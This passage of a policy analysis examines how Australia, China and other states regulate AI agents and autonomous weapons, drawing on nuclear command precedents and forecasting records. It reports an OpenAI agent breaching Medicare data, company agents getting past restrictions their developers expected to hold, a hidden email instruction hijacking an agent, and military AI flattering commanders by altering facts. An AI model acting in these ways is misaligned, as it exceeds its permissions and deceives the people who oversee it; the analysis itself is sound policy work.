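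The reporting requirement should be the easiest part to pass. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to report them, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies that report in time may get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. That could encourage honesty, but it might also let a careless company avoid punishment by reporting promptly. OpenAI will probably face no penalty. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

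A company could comply with every measure announced so far and still build highly autonomous agents. Reporting makes agents more transparent after an accident, and outside testing may make them more controllable. The proposed offense would give companies a strong reason to contain their agents, but they could reasonably respond by sealing their test environments better rather than making their models less autonomous.

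| Official response | Status | Effect on agents |
|---|---|---|
| UK Cyber Shield | First phase funded | Builds automated defenses, with agents among the aims |
| Australian advice on cyber defense | Guidance | Limits what agents should do without approval |
| Joint guidance from five countries | Guidance | Tells organizations not to use agents they can't contain |
| Australian AI law | Planned for 2027 | Requires reporting and independent testing |

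Only two of the responses would limit agents' actions, and both are guidance that organizations can ignore. The planned law would be binding, but the government has not announced any limits on autonomy in it. This could change, as more details of the standards are due by the end of 2026. Leaving aside China's restrictions on agents, none of these responses would keep AI a tool.

### Harm, blame and memory

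Ordinary cyberattacks have done far more harm than the Medicare breach. The OpenAI agent apparently saw no patient records, and Albanese called the direct effects minor. By contrast, a 2024 attack on MediSecure, an Australian electronic prescription service, exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration. In July 2026, a breach at Origin Energy, the country's largest electricity and gas provider, exposed the bank and credit card details of around 900,000 customers.

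The smaller incident got so much attention partly because it was easy to tell whom to blame. The agent belonged to a famous foreign company whose chief executive the prime minister could contact. The people behind an ordinary cyberattack are usually harder to identify, and a suspected government can deny involvement, as China did. Blame also makes managers reluctant to give defensive agents much freedom, at least until an attack is so damaging that people start asking why the defenses were so slow. If an analyst fails to stop an intruder, most people will blame the intruder, but if her own agent shuts down a hospital's network by mistake, they will blame her or the company.

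How much an accident restrains a government also depends on whose agent caused it. The Medicare breach was like e in the two-state game, the harm from a rival's agents, because the agent belonged to OpenAI. The breach gives Australia good reason to regulate the company, but it doesn't make Australia's own defensive agents less useful. When Albanese announced the new rules, Cybersecurity Minister Tony Burke said the government should use the technology to "find vulnerabilities before others do". After the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned about the risks of agents but also called them a potentially "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. The incidents would restrain governments more if officials concluded that their own agents might ignore limits in the same way, which would raise c, the expected loss from accidents.

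The public may forget accidents that support controlling AI agents sooner than attacks that support using them as defenders. Experts were calling the PHP emergency overblown within a month, but attackers keep causing new emergencies. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in its latest reporting year. Accidents by companies' agents have also been frequent in 2026, and OpenAI disclosed six other cases the week before the Medicare announcement. But these accidents have mostly done little visible damage, and voters may lose interest if that continues.

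The UK has already committed money to Cyber Shield, while Australia's regulator still needs parliament to pass a law. If a major attack hits Australia before the vote, lawmakers may well add exemptions for defensive agents. Another breach by a company's agent would more likely lead to tougher penalties. If that breach harmed patients, it might also lead to the first binding limits on what such agents may do.

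## China: restrictions on AI agents and military autonomy

China's leaders restrict AI agents in some settings, but they are also paying for a great deal of software that acts without asking. They were already restricting agents inside the government in March 2026. A tools-only policy would seem to suit them, since the Communist Party commands the army, censors the internet and punishes officials who step out of line, and one might expect it to dislike software that acts on its own.

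### The OpenClaw notices

OpenClaw is an AI agent, created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, that clears inboxes, books restaurants and takes instructions through messaging apps. In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office devices, according to The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*. Some employees also could not use it on personal phones connected to the company network, and one source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval before use. Several institutions had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal.

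The notices gave security as the reason. OpenClaw can read private data, take in material from strangers and send information out. For example, a stranger's email could contain a hidden instruction to forward a bank's client list, and the agent might obey it. China's official vulnerability database published security guidelines for OpenClaw, and the central bank issued a warning about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

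In the offices with an outright ban, the state took OpenClaw away because of national security concerns. This is one of the clearest cases of security pressure favoring tools over agents, although the details come from anonymous sources. But the notices concerned only one program, which had unusually dangerous permissions, and offices that need only prior approval can still run it. In the same weeks, cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi offered multimillion-yuan subsidies to startups that built on OpenClaw.

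### Rules for chatbots and rules for agents

China's earlier AI rules dealt mainly with generative AI. They required companies to file their models with regulators, moderate content and comply with data rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer about the Tiananmen Square protests is a political problem even if it takes no actions, so a government that prizes political control has reason to restrict tools as well as agents.

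In July 2026, the operators of the chatbots Doubao and Qwen announced that they would close their personalized "agents" as new rules on humanlike AI services took effect (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*). Some users complained about losing long-term companions. These "agents" were chat characters, so their closure is another example of China regulating conversation rather than banning software that takes actions.

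China issued its first national policy on agents in the ordinary sense on May 8, 2026. It distinguishes decisions only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's authorization, and decisions an agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. In sensitive sectors, regulators will determine where companies may use agents and can require filing, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the policy relies mostly on companies assessing themselves.

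If the electricity company were Chinese, regulators might let the hunter block a suspicious connection by itself, require authorization before it locked an administrator's account, and leave the decision to disconnect a substation to a person. The company would have a supervised agent barred from some actions. How strict these limits are in practice will depend on the standards regulators write for each industry.

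In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official explains that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions create risks of privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of control. The official also cites a national target of more than 70 percent adoption for agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027. Chongqing aims for over 90 percent by 2030, according to the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). A Shanghai government tender budgets about 66 million yuan for a project that includes shared agents for city services. The national and Chongqing targets show that these governments do not want AI to remain a tool.

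Officials plan to keep control partly by making agents traceable. Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that a national standard provides for digital identities for agents. Beijing also wants the companies that make agents to stay Chinese. Shortly before the May policy, it ordered the parties to undo a foreign purchase of the agent company Manus. In *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, China Policy interprets the order as a sign that agents are now a strategically sensitive industry.

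According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that limits on computing power, spending and permissions, along with the ability to shut a system down, will contain agents well enough. In the two-state game, these experts would set c, the expected loss from accidents, low. In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got past restrictions that their developers had expected to hold, which is a reason to doubt the experts' view.

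### Intelligentized warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare. The term first appeared in an official document in 2019, and no Chinese law or white paper defines it, according to Toyo Keizai's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*. Li Minghai, a senior colonel at China's National Defense University, describes it as integrated warfare, fought with intelligent weapons and matching tactics, on land, at sea, and in the air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and people's minds.

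That definition leaves open whether a machine may decide to attack. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) found that participants in the PLA's internal debate assumed "human-machine collaborative decision making", with AI and officers complementing each other in command. This description would fit both an officer choosing from a list of targets and software that directs 50 drones while an officer watches.

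The PLA's own newspaper, PLA Daily, is more specific about who is in charge. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports a keyword search of more than 145,000 of its articles. The number stating that a human commander has final authority over AI, or final responsibility for its use, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. However, articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the increase mostly reflects greater coverage of that subject.

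The usual argument in PLA Daily is that no machine can bear responsibility for a war. Lim found that operational arguments for human command outnumbered arguments about party control by well over 20 to one. This counts against the theory that political control makes China cautious about autonomy. But Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio, because officers may use professional language to defend their own position against politicians.

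A commander can also have final authority without approving each attack. PLA Daily describes a progression from a human in the loop to a human on the loop and then out of it, in which commanders delegate limited autonomy and can still intervene. An officer who sent a swarm into the Taiwan Strait could claim to have kept final authority if the swarm could be recalled by that officer. After talks with Washington in November 2026, Beijing said that AI should always be under human control, wording that would allow the same claim.

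Chinese military authors also have doubts about tool-style AI. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026, PLA Daily called it a "severe threat" when AI models alter facts to match their users' biases. For example, a general who believes that a beach is lightly defended might get an assessment that agrees. Keeping the general in charge of the decision would not remove this danger, and could make it worse if nobody on the staff dared to disagree either.

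### What the army wants to buy

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and studies those for command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. Most of the targeting requests sought help finding, identifying and tracking targets, which a tool can do. Other requests sought systems to forecast political events from news and social media.

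Some requests went further. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. An officer who had to approve one maneuver per aircraft per minute would have less than a second for each, so the aircraft would have to do much of their own flying. The officer could still approve the attacks. The PLA also asked for software that collects data on network activity and takes defensive action against vulnerabilities, which sounds much like the hunter.

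The small budgets and three-to-six-month deadlines suggest that many of these projects were prototypes. The requests show what some part of the PLA wanted, but not whether it got a working system or put one into service.

China has displayed its drone swarms more openly, including the Atlas system on state television. In September, a research institute of the state-owned arms maker CETC described the swarms' abilities in an article, which Global Times summarized in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. According to CETC, swarms of identical drones can reorganize after losses or jamming, screen targets and divide up tasks, but they still have trouble spotting small targets in cluttered surroundings and working with vehicles on land and at sea. The limits CETC admits are probably more reliable than the abilities it claims, since it sells this technology. The article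 does not specify whether a person must approve each target.

### Distrust as a reason for restraint

Each PLA commander shares responsibility for the unit with a political commissar, and a party committee supervises the most important decisions, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). A swarm that chose its own targets would leave the commissar and the committee little to supervise after launch. The PLA's culture also discourages officers from deviating from high-level directives, according to ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). Officers who have seen their superiors purged have little to gain by releasing an autonomous weapon that might sink the wrong ship.

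The PLA has not settled how much initiative to allow even its human officers. From July to November 2026, PLA Daily published at least four articles favoring more freedom for frontline commanders, according to DroneXL. An October commentary said that units in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level". It proposed that a unit's authority expand automatically under sudden threat and shrink afterward. Two air force researchers praised Ukraine's Delta software, which lets troops hit a target without seeking further approval, provided the target is in their area and they already have the authority.

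The October commentary still reserved strategic and campaign-level operations for central command. If Beijing hesitates to let a captain fire without permission, it may hesitate even more to let a machine do so. In *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅰ)*, the columnist Gertz describes a 2025 report by two PLA officers who expected unmanned warfare to become a primary form of combat but wanted the party to keep control of operations. An analyst quoted in the second part of Gertz's column thinks mandatory political oversight could make PLA units slower than US and allied forces that delegate more. If so, party control would put the PLA at a disadvantage in battle, and the party would feel the most pressure to loosen that control once a war was going badly.

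### Distrust as a reason for autonomy

The same distrust could make machines attractive, because software has no faction or patron and headquarters can change it with an update. According to ISW, the party has expelled more than 100 officials in its purge of the PLA's senior leadership since 2022, and the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, has shrunk from seven members to two, one of whom is Xi Jinping. Lim writes that the two generals who came under investigation in January 2026 were the last at the top with substantial operational experience, and cites an estimate that barely a fifth of key posts have permanent holders.

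Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want decision-support systems partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgment. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that Beijing also hopes AI will offset the army's lack of modern combat experience. US pressure adds to the demand. Many of the PLA's requests were for ways to find ships and submarines, an area where the United States has an advantage. A Chinese drone that lost its radio link near an American fleet would also be cut off from its operator, like a Ukrainian drone near a Russian jammer.

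However, most of this evidence concerns tools. A decision-support system lets headquarters rely less on the judgment of its staff, but a person still has to give the order. An army can therefore replace much human judgment without fielding autonomous weapons. The distinction between tools and agents would mean little if officers were afraid to overrule the software. That would be the situation Armstrong described, in which people constantly consult a tool and always follow its advice.

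Lim doubts that the replacement would work. Officers who fear a purge may exaggerate their units' readiness, and a system trained on their reports will learn the exaggerations. China's military leadership knows about the false reports, since its new disciplinary regulations warn against "fabricated training results". But Lim found no PLA Daily article that connected the political pressure to misreport with the quality of data for military AI.

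Lim notes that systems relying on cameras and sonar are much less exposed to this problem. The software that guides a drone to a ship may therefore work well even if the software that advises Xi on whether his army is ready for war is unreliable. A leader who discovered this might reasonably keep strategic decisions for himself and give weapons more autonomy, which could be dangerous.

### Telling the two apart

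Larger AI budgets, more swarm displays and further promises of human control are compatible with either explanation. Evidence of what Chinese drones do in exercises when they lose contact with their operators would be more informative. If they return home, fear of losing control is probably the stronger motive, but not if they carry on and choose new targets.

Another sign would be how the PLA treats officers who disagree with the software. A rule that officers must justify overriding a recommendation would suggest that their superiors trust the software more than the officers, while punishing officers for accepting a bad recommendation would suggest the opposite. If Beijing let drones attack without approval in situations where human commanders still needed it, distrust of officers would be the likely reason. The need for speed would be enough to explain a decision to relax the rules for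 both.

Filling the empty posts would further test why the PLA wants AI decision-support systems. If it wants them mainly to make up for missing or untrusted commanders, its interest should weaken once Xi has appointed experienced people he trusts. If it wants them for speed or to counter the United States, the new appointments will make little difference.

Outsiders can see very little of China's military AI. In Ukraine, investigators could take apart Russian drones and read the code, but there is no comparable wreckage from Chinese drones. The procurement requests exclude classified projects and are no longer online. PLA Daily prints only what the military leadership authorizes, so its silence about corrupted data could mean that officers haven't noticed the problem or that they can't mention it.

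Chinese planners have a much better view of the United States. They can read that the Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command and expects, according to its targeting doctrine, that it may need "completely autonomous systems". They should therefore estimate that p, the chance that their rival will adopt autonomous weapons, is high. That gives them a reason to build such weapons too, whatever they think of their own officers.

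## Nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons: limits that states have accepted or refused

Two states that each expect the other to build autonomous weapons can still try to agree on a limit. Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. Washington and Moscow could have let machines decide when to launch, but as far as outsiders can tell, both left that decision to people through decades of hostility. Diplomats have discussed a limit on autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and in November 2026 they again postponed deciding on one.

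### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on its allies' aircraft. Members of Congress worried that the United States might have legally "lost possession" of those weapons, according to a briefing reposted by OpEdNews. The National Security Archive quotes two other fears from the period, "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to allies until plans for a lock were under way.

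The lock, called a permissive action link, keeps a nuclear weapon from firing until someone enters a code. The weapon's crew gets the code from its superiors only when they authorize the crew to fire. Kennedy's order of June 6, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962), committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those that US forces held. Nine months later, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the project top priority.

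Many commanders disliked the idea of locking nuclear weapons with a code. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they thought the weapons in Europe were already safe enough. If Soviet bombers had destroyed a headquarters in West Germany in the first minutes of a war, missile crews waiting for its code would have been unable to use their weapons before the next bombers arrived. Even a task force that wanted the locks installed quickly feared that command posts in Europe were so vulnerable that an attack might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorize their use. Officials chose the word "permissive" for the lock's name partly because it sounded less restrictive than the original.

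The United States took longer to decide on locks for its missiles at home. In August 1963, the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed the decision for Minuteman, a long-range missile based there, until a feasibility report was ready.

A permissive action link is a lock that physically prevents a crew from firing a nuclear weapon without a code, even if the crew panics or decides that the rule requiring approval no longer makes sense. By contrast, a single official can waive the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons. The lock gives the people who hold the codes more control over nuclear weapons without taking away any of their options, which is a large part of why a president would want it. A ban on autonomous weapons would take an option away from presidents and generals, so they have much less reason to want one.

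### What Perimeter automated

Soviet leaders worried that an American first strike could kill them and cut their lines to the missile bases, leaving nobody to give the launch order. In Russia today, three people have a briefcase that can send permission to launch: the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. The missile forces need a code from at least two of them, according to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019). Perimeter, the backup system that Western media call the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985 or 1986, depending on the source.

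The Soviet Dead Hand system uses sensors to detect the shaking, light and pressure of nuclear explosions, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. *Dead Hand System*, a page on the hobbyist wiki HFUnderground, describes what happens if the sensors detect an attack. The system checks whether its lines to the General Staff still work. If they do, and nothing more happens for 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down on the assumption that the leaders are alive. If the lines are dead, it bypasses the normal chain of command and passes launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker.

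If those officers decide to retaliate, command missiles fly over the country and broadcast the launch order. The surviving nuclear missiles can then launch even if their crews are dead.

On this account, Perimeter automatically detects an attack, transfers authority and delivers the order, but people still decide whether to launch. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command, visited the bunkers in the early 1980s. A column about him in West Hawaii Today (2012) says a handful of duty officers would have made the decision. Beudot puts the number at three.

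This counts as a human in the loop, but it is a weak form of human control. The officers would be deep underground, unable to reach their superiors, and dependent on the system's own readings. They might have no way to tell whether the capital had been destroyed or an earthquake had coincided with a broken cable.

It is unclear whether Perimeter could also launch without them. Ryabikhin writes that its capabilities are unknown and that most of what circulates about it is rumor. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty, but that does not establish how much it does by itself. Ryabikhin also mentions unconfirmed claims that the system's central component relies on AI. Some of the confusion may arise because the missiles can launch without living crews, which is easy to mistake for launching without a human order.

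In a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another Soviet source said Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who trusts the system can wait to see whether a radar warning of incoming missiles is wrong, instead of deciding immediately for fear of losing the ability to retaliate. Automating one step can therefore give people more time at another. In the two-state game, Perimeter lowers v₂, the loss to a state that holds back.

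That reasoning is sound, though it is convenient for a doomsday system's defenders. It holds even if the system is secret, because only Soviet leaders needed to know about it. But the system could deter the Americans only if they knew it existed, so Yarynich thought hiding it was "utter stupidity."

The Soviet Union automated its warning systems more fully. According to Ryabikhin, designers of its early-warning satellites planned to let an operator assess the images but later removed that option. They argued that highly qualified experts had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and could be emotional. The system raises the threat level by itself, though an operator can still argue through a separate channel that a warning is a mistake. A leader could therefore keep full authority over the launch while relying on a machine to report whether an attack had begun.

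### Pledges on nuclear use

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the statement and reports that China's official summary echoed it. This was the first such step between the two countries, though it wasn't clear whether further talks or action would follow.

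Similarly, the US defense law passed the next month makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Positive" means that a person must act for a launch to happen. A system that launched unless someone objected within five minutes would not meet this requirement. But this is a statement of policy, and a later Congress could repeal it.

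Both texts cover the decision to launch but not most of what leads up to it. An AI system could detect incoming missiles, estimate where they will land and recommend a response, and a president with only a few minutes to decide could approve it. That system would be a tool, but the president would be as exposed to automation bias as a Patriot crew. The time to decide may also shrink. Asia Financial cites a Pentagon forecast that China will probably keep many of its nuclear weapons at higher readiness by 2030.

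Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin could have extended the pledge to Russia, which has Perimeter, when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The four points of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) cover UN reform, petroleum, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war, which the three leaders said "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the declaration doesn't mention AI or human control.

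### The Geneva conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members held a review conference in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026. According to A News, a group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but had not settled whether it would be legally binding.

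Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiating binding rules. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. In October, 163 states had backed a UN committee resolution calling for negotiations.

The majority couldn't outvote the opponents because the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Under the final text, the experts are to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years and recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. Advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction, according to an Associated Press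 report carried by WFTV.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty is still possible. Her praise is partly fair, since the experts now have to produce a text, but the consensus rule will still apply when they finish. At the convention's 2021 review conference, resistance from Russia, the United States and others also sent the subject back to the experts, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported. US diplomats argued then that a nonbinding text could clarify what existing law requires and encourage responsible behavior. Such a text could also include countries that would never sign a treaty, though those countries could ignore it during a war.

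Even the treaty that campaigners want would allow many armed AI agents. According to A News, the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles could remain legal. Directive 3000.09 is also more lenient toward such defenses, but it lets senior officials approve weapons that attack people.

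Supporters could take the issue to the UN General Assembly, where one state can't block a vote. Or a group of willing countries could agree on a treaty and put pressure on the others, which Stern says largely worked for antipersonnel mines. Such a treaty might make autonomous weapons less respectable and discourage some suppliers. Its main weakness is that the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out, while a country like Panama would give up little by promising not to build drone swarms.

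### What Trump and Xi agreed

After a US-China summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's statement also mentioned the channel and said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

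If a Chinese drone attacked an American ship by mistake, Beijing could use a channel like this to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. Washington would then have an alternative to assuming it was deliberate. But the channel doesn't limit what either country may build.

The November meeting in Shenzhen seemed to go further. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but doesn't mention military decisions.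 VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

| What officials announced | Who described it | Written statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Both governments, September | Yes |
| AI under human control | Xi, November | Yes, in China's account |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, November | No details published |
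| Humans in military AI decisions | Bessent, November | None, according to VOA |

Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, this would rule out the automatic mode of a Patriot battery. In the same interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An admiral who ordered an attack on a fleet and released 500 drones to choose their own targets would meet that requirement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

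An unwritten understanding between two presidents can still have some value, especially if their diplomats later write it down, but military planners can do little with a television interview. The 2024 nuclear pledge is narrower and much better documented, since the White House published the sentence and Beijing's summary was consistent with it.

Neither side seems to regard the new understanding as a reason to slow down. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Bessent insisted the United States "must stay ahead" in AI. Eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, a Pentagon memo set deadlines for the new Autonomous Warfare Command. The article also reports that two bills Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to protect human judgment in military AI have not passed.

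### Why the nuclear limit was easier to accept

The difference in how much harm a mistake could do probably explains most of the contrast. A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people and bring retaliation on the country that made it. In the two-state game, c is therefore probably greater than v₂ for a nuclear launch, so a state would keep its limit whatever its rival did. A drone that attacks the wrong truck may kill the driver, and armies have accepted errors of that size since they began using artillery.

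Automation also offers a nuclear power less than it offers a drone operator. A drone near a jammer may need autonomy to hit its target, but a missile does the same damage whether a person or a computer orders the launch. The main military gain from automating a nuclear launch is therefore the ability to retaliate after the leaders are dead, which Perimeter was designed to provide. Soviet leaders automated more when their v₂ was high, as the game would predict, but apparently still left the last decision to officers.

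Speed matters for both nuclear weapons and drones. But a nuclear crew needs to receive its code only once, before launch, while a pilot who wants to approve a drone's final attack needs a radio link until the last few seconds.

Having a person approve each attack would take fewer people than one might expect from the number of weapons. If a person spent one minute approving each attack by the 3 million first-person-view drones that Ukraine's forces were due to receive in 2025, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working full-time for a year. But attacks aren't evenly spread, and if 1,000 drones reached their targets in the same ten minutes, the army would need 100 people ready to approve them, all with working radio links.

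### What an inspector could check

Missile launchers are large and hard to hide, so a rival can count them. New START capped deployed American and Russian strategic weapons until it expired in February 2026, as Ozimek (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. The treaty let inspectors visit bases and compare the weapons there with declared numbers, although the visits stopped in 2020. A drone's approval step is software, so an army could change it the day after an inspection.

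New START didn't verify human control of nuclear launches. It limited the number of weapons and left each government to decide how to order a launch. An American inspector could count Russian missiles without learning what Perimeter, Russia's launch system, would do in a war. Human control seems to have lasted without inspections because each side had its own reasons to want it. A state that would keep people in charge regardless of what its rival did has little need to check on the rival.

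Verification matters much more for drones, because a state may be willing to give up autonomous target selection only if it knows its rival has done so too.

Inspectors could check some hardware. A treaty could require every armed drone to have a working receiver, and investigators could look for one in the wreckage. This would expose drones like Russia's later V2Us, which had no external link, but if a drone did have a receiver, it wouldn't show whether a person had approved the drone's attack.

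A lock like the permissive action link would be harder to bypass if someone outside the army using the drones held the codes. Washington could impose this on its allies because it owned the nuclear weapons and could refuse to send more. A country that exports drones could try the same with its customers, but they would probably object. The US government now requires that no company be able to disable the AI its forces depend on, and a foreign army buying American drones could reasonably ask for the same assurance.

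## Forecasting which way a state will go

Nuclear weapons also provide the longest record of attempts to predict what states will do with a dangerous technology. As a presidential candidate in 1960, John F. Kennedy said there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by 1964, according to Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). Five countries had tested a bomb by the end of 1964. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) recounts that in March 1963, as president, he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four. There are nine now, more than six decades after that warning.

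### The nuclear record

Kennedy's mistake was common. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed forecasts made since the start of the Cold War and found that most overestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread. Independent experts overestimated it more than intelligence agencies did. Until China's first test in 1964, experts also worried mainly about industrialized countries, most of which never built a bomb. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery sees the false belief in 2003 that Iraq had nuclear weapons as part of the same decades-old pattern.

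A few forecasters did better. In Arms Control Wonk's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), Michael Krepon credits George Quester, who was cautiously optimistic in 1973, and Lewis Dunn, who predicted in 1982 that sensible policies could keep the spread slow and limited. Quester thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made nuclear weapons less respectable. But Krepon picked these two forecasts after he knew the outcome, and among so many forecasts some were bound to be right.

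In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues ran a fairer test by scoring misses as well as hits. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and could score the last answers in 2022. Over 25 years, 12 percent of the changes they asked about took place.

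The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.25. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. Both groups overestimated the risk of proliferation, the specialists by less. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, where specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. Those forecasts were too low on average.

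The samples included only four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. Still, the results suggest that forecasting a security decision decades ahead isn't hopeless if the question is clear and the subject changes slowly. Specialists had an edge in forecasting nuclear status but not borders, and a state's policy on AI agents may resemble either.

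### Why forecasters expected too many bombs

Intelligence analysts focused on which countries could build a bomb and gave too little thought to which ones wanted to. In *The Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) partly blames the word "proliferation", which a nuclear strategist borrowed from biology in 1961. Cells keep dividing unless something stops them, so the metaphor makes the spread of weapons look automatic and leaves out political choice.

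Pelopidas also argues that experts remembered the countries that unexpectedly built nuclear weapons and forgot the larger number that unexpectedly did not. After South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, US intelligence agencies stayed suspicious long after international inspectors had finished their work. When nobody found nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, experts first suggested that Iraq had moved them to Syria or destroyed them just before the invasion.

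Some people describe the move to AI agents as inevitable. Gwern's essay has tools "wanting" to be agents, and Mykhailo Fedorov called killer drones an inevitable next step. They may be right about the direction, but a forecaster who starts by assuming so will probably count each new agent as confirmation and treat any state that holds back as merely late.

Some of the early forecasts may also have failed because governments acted on them. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World* (2020) credits the slow spread of nuclear weapons to treaties, US promises to defend allies, and penalties such as sanctions. Kennedy's warnings helped make the case for measures like these. A forecast that there will be ten nuclear powers "unless we do something" only covers the case where governments don't act, so it isn't refuted if they do.

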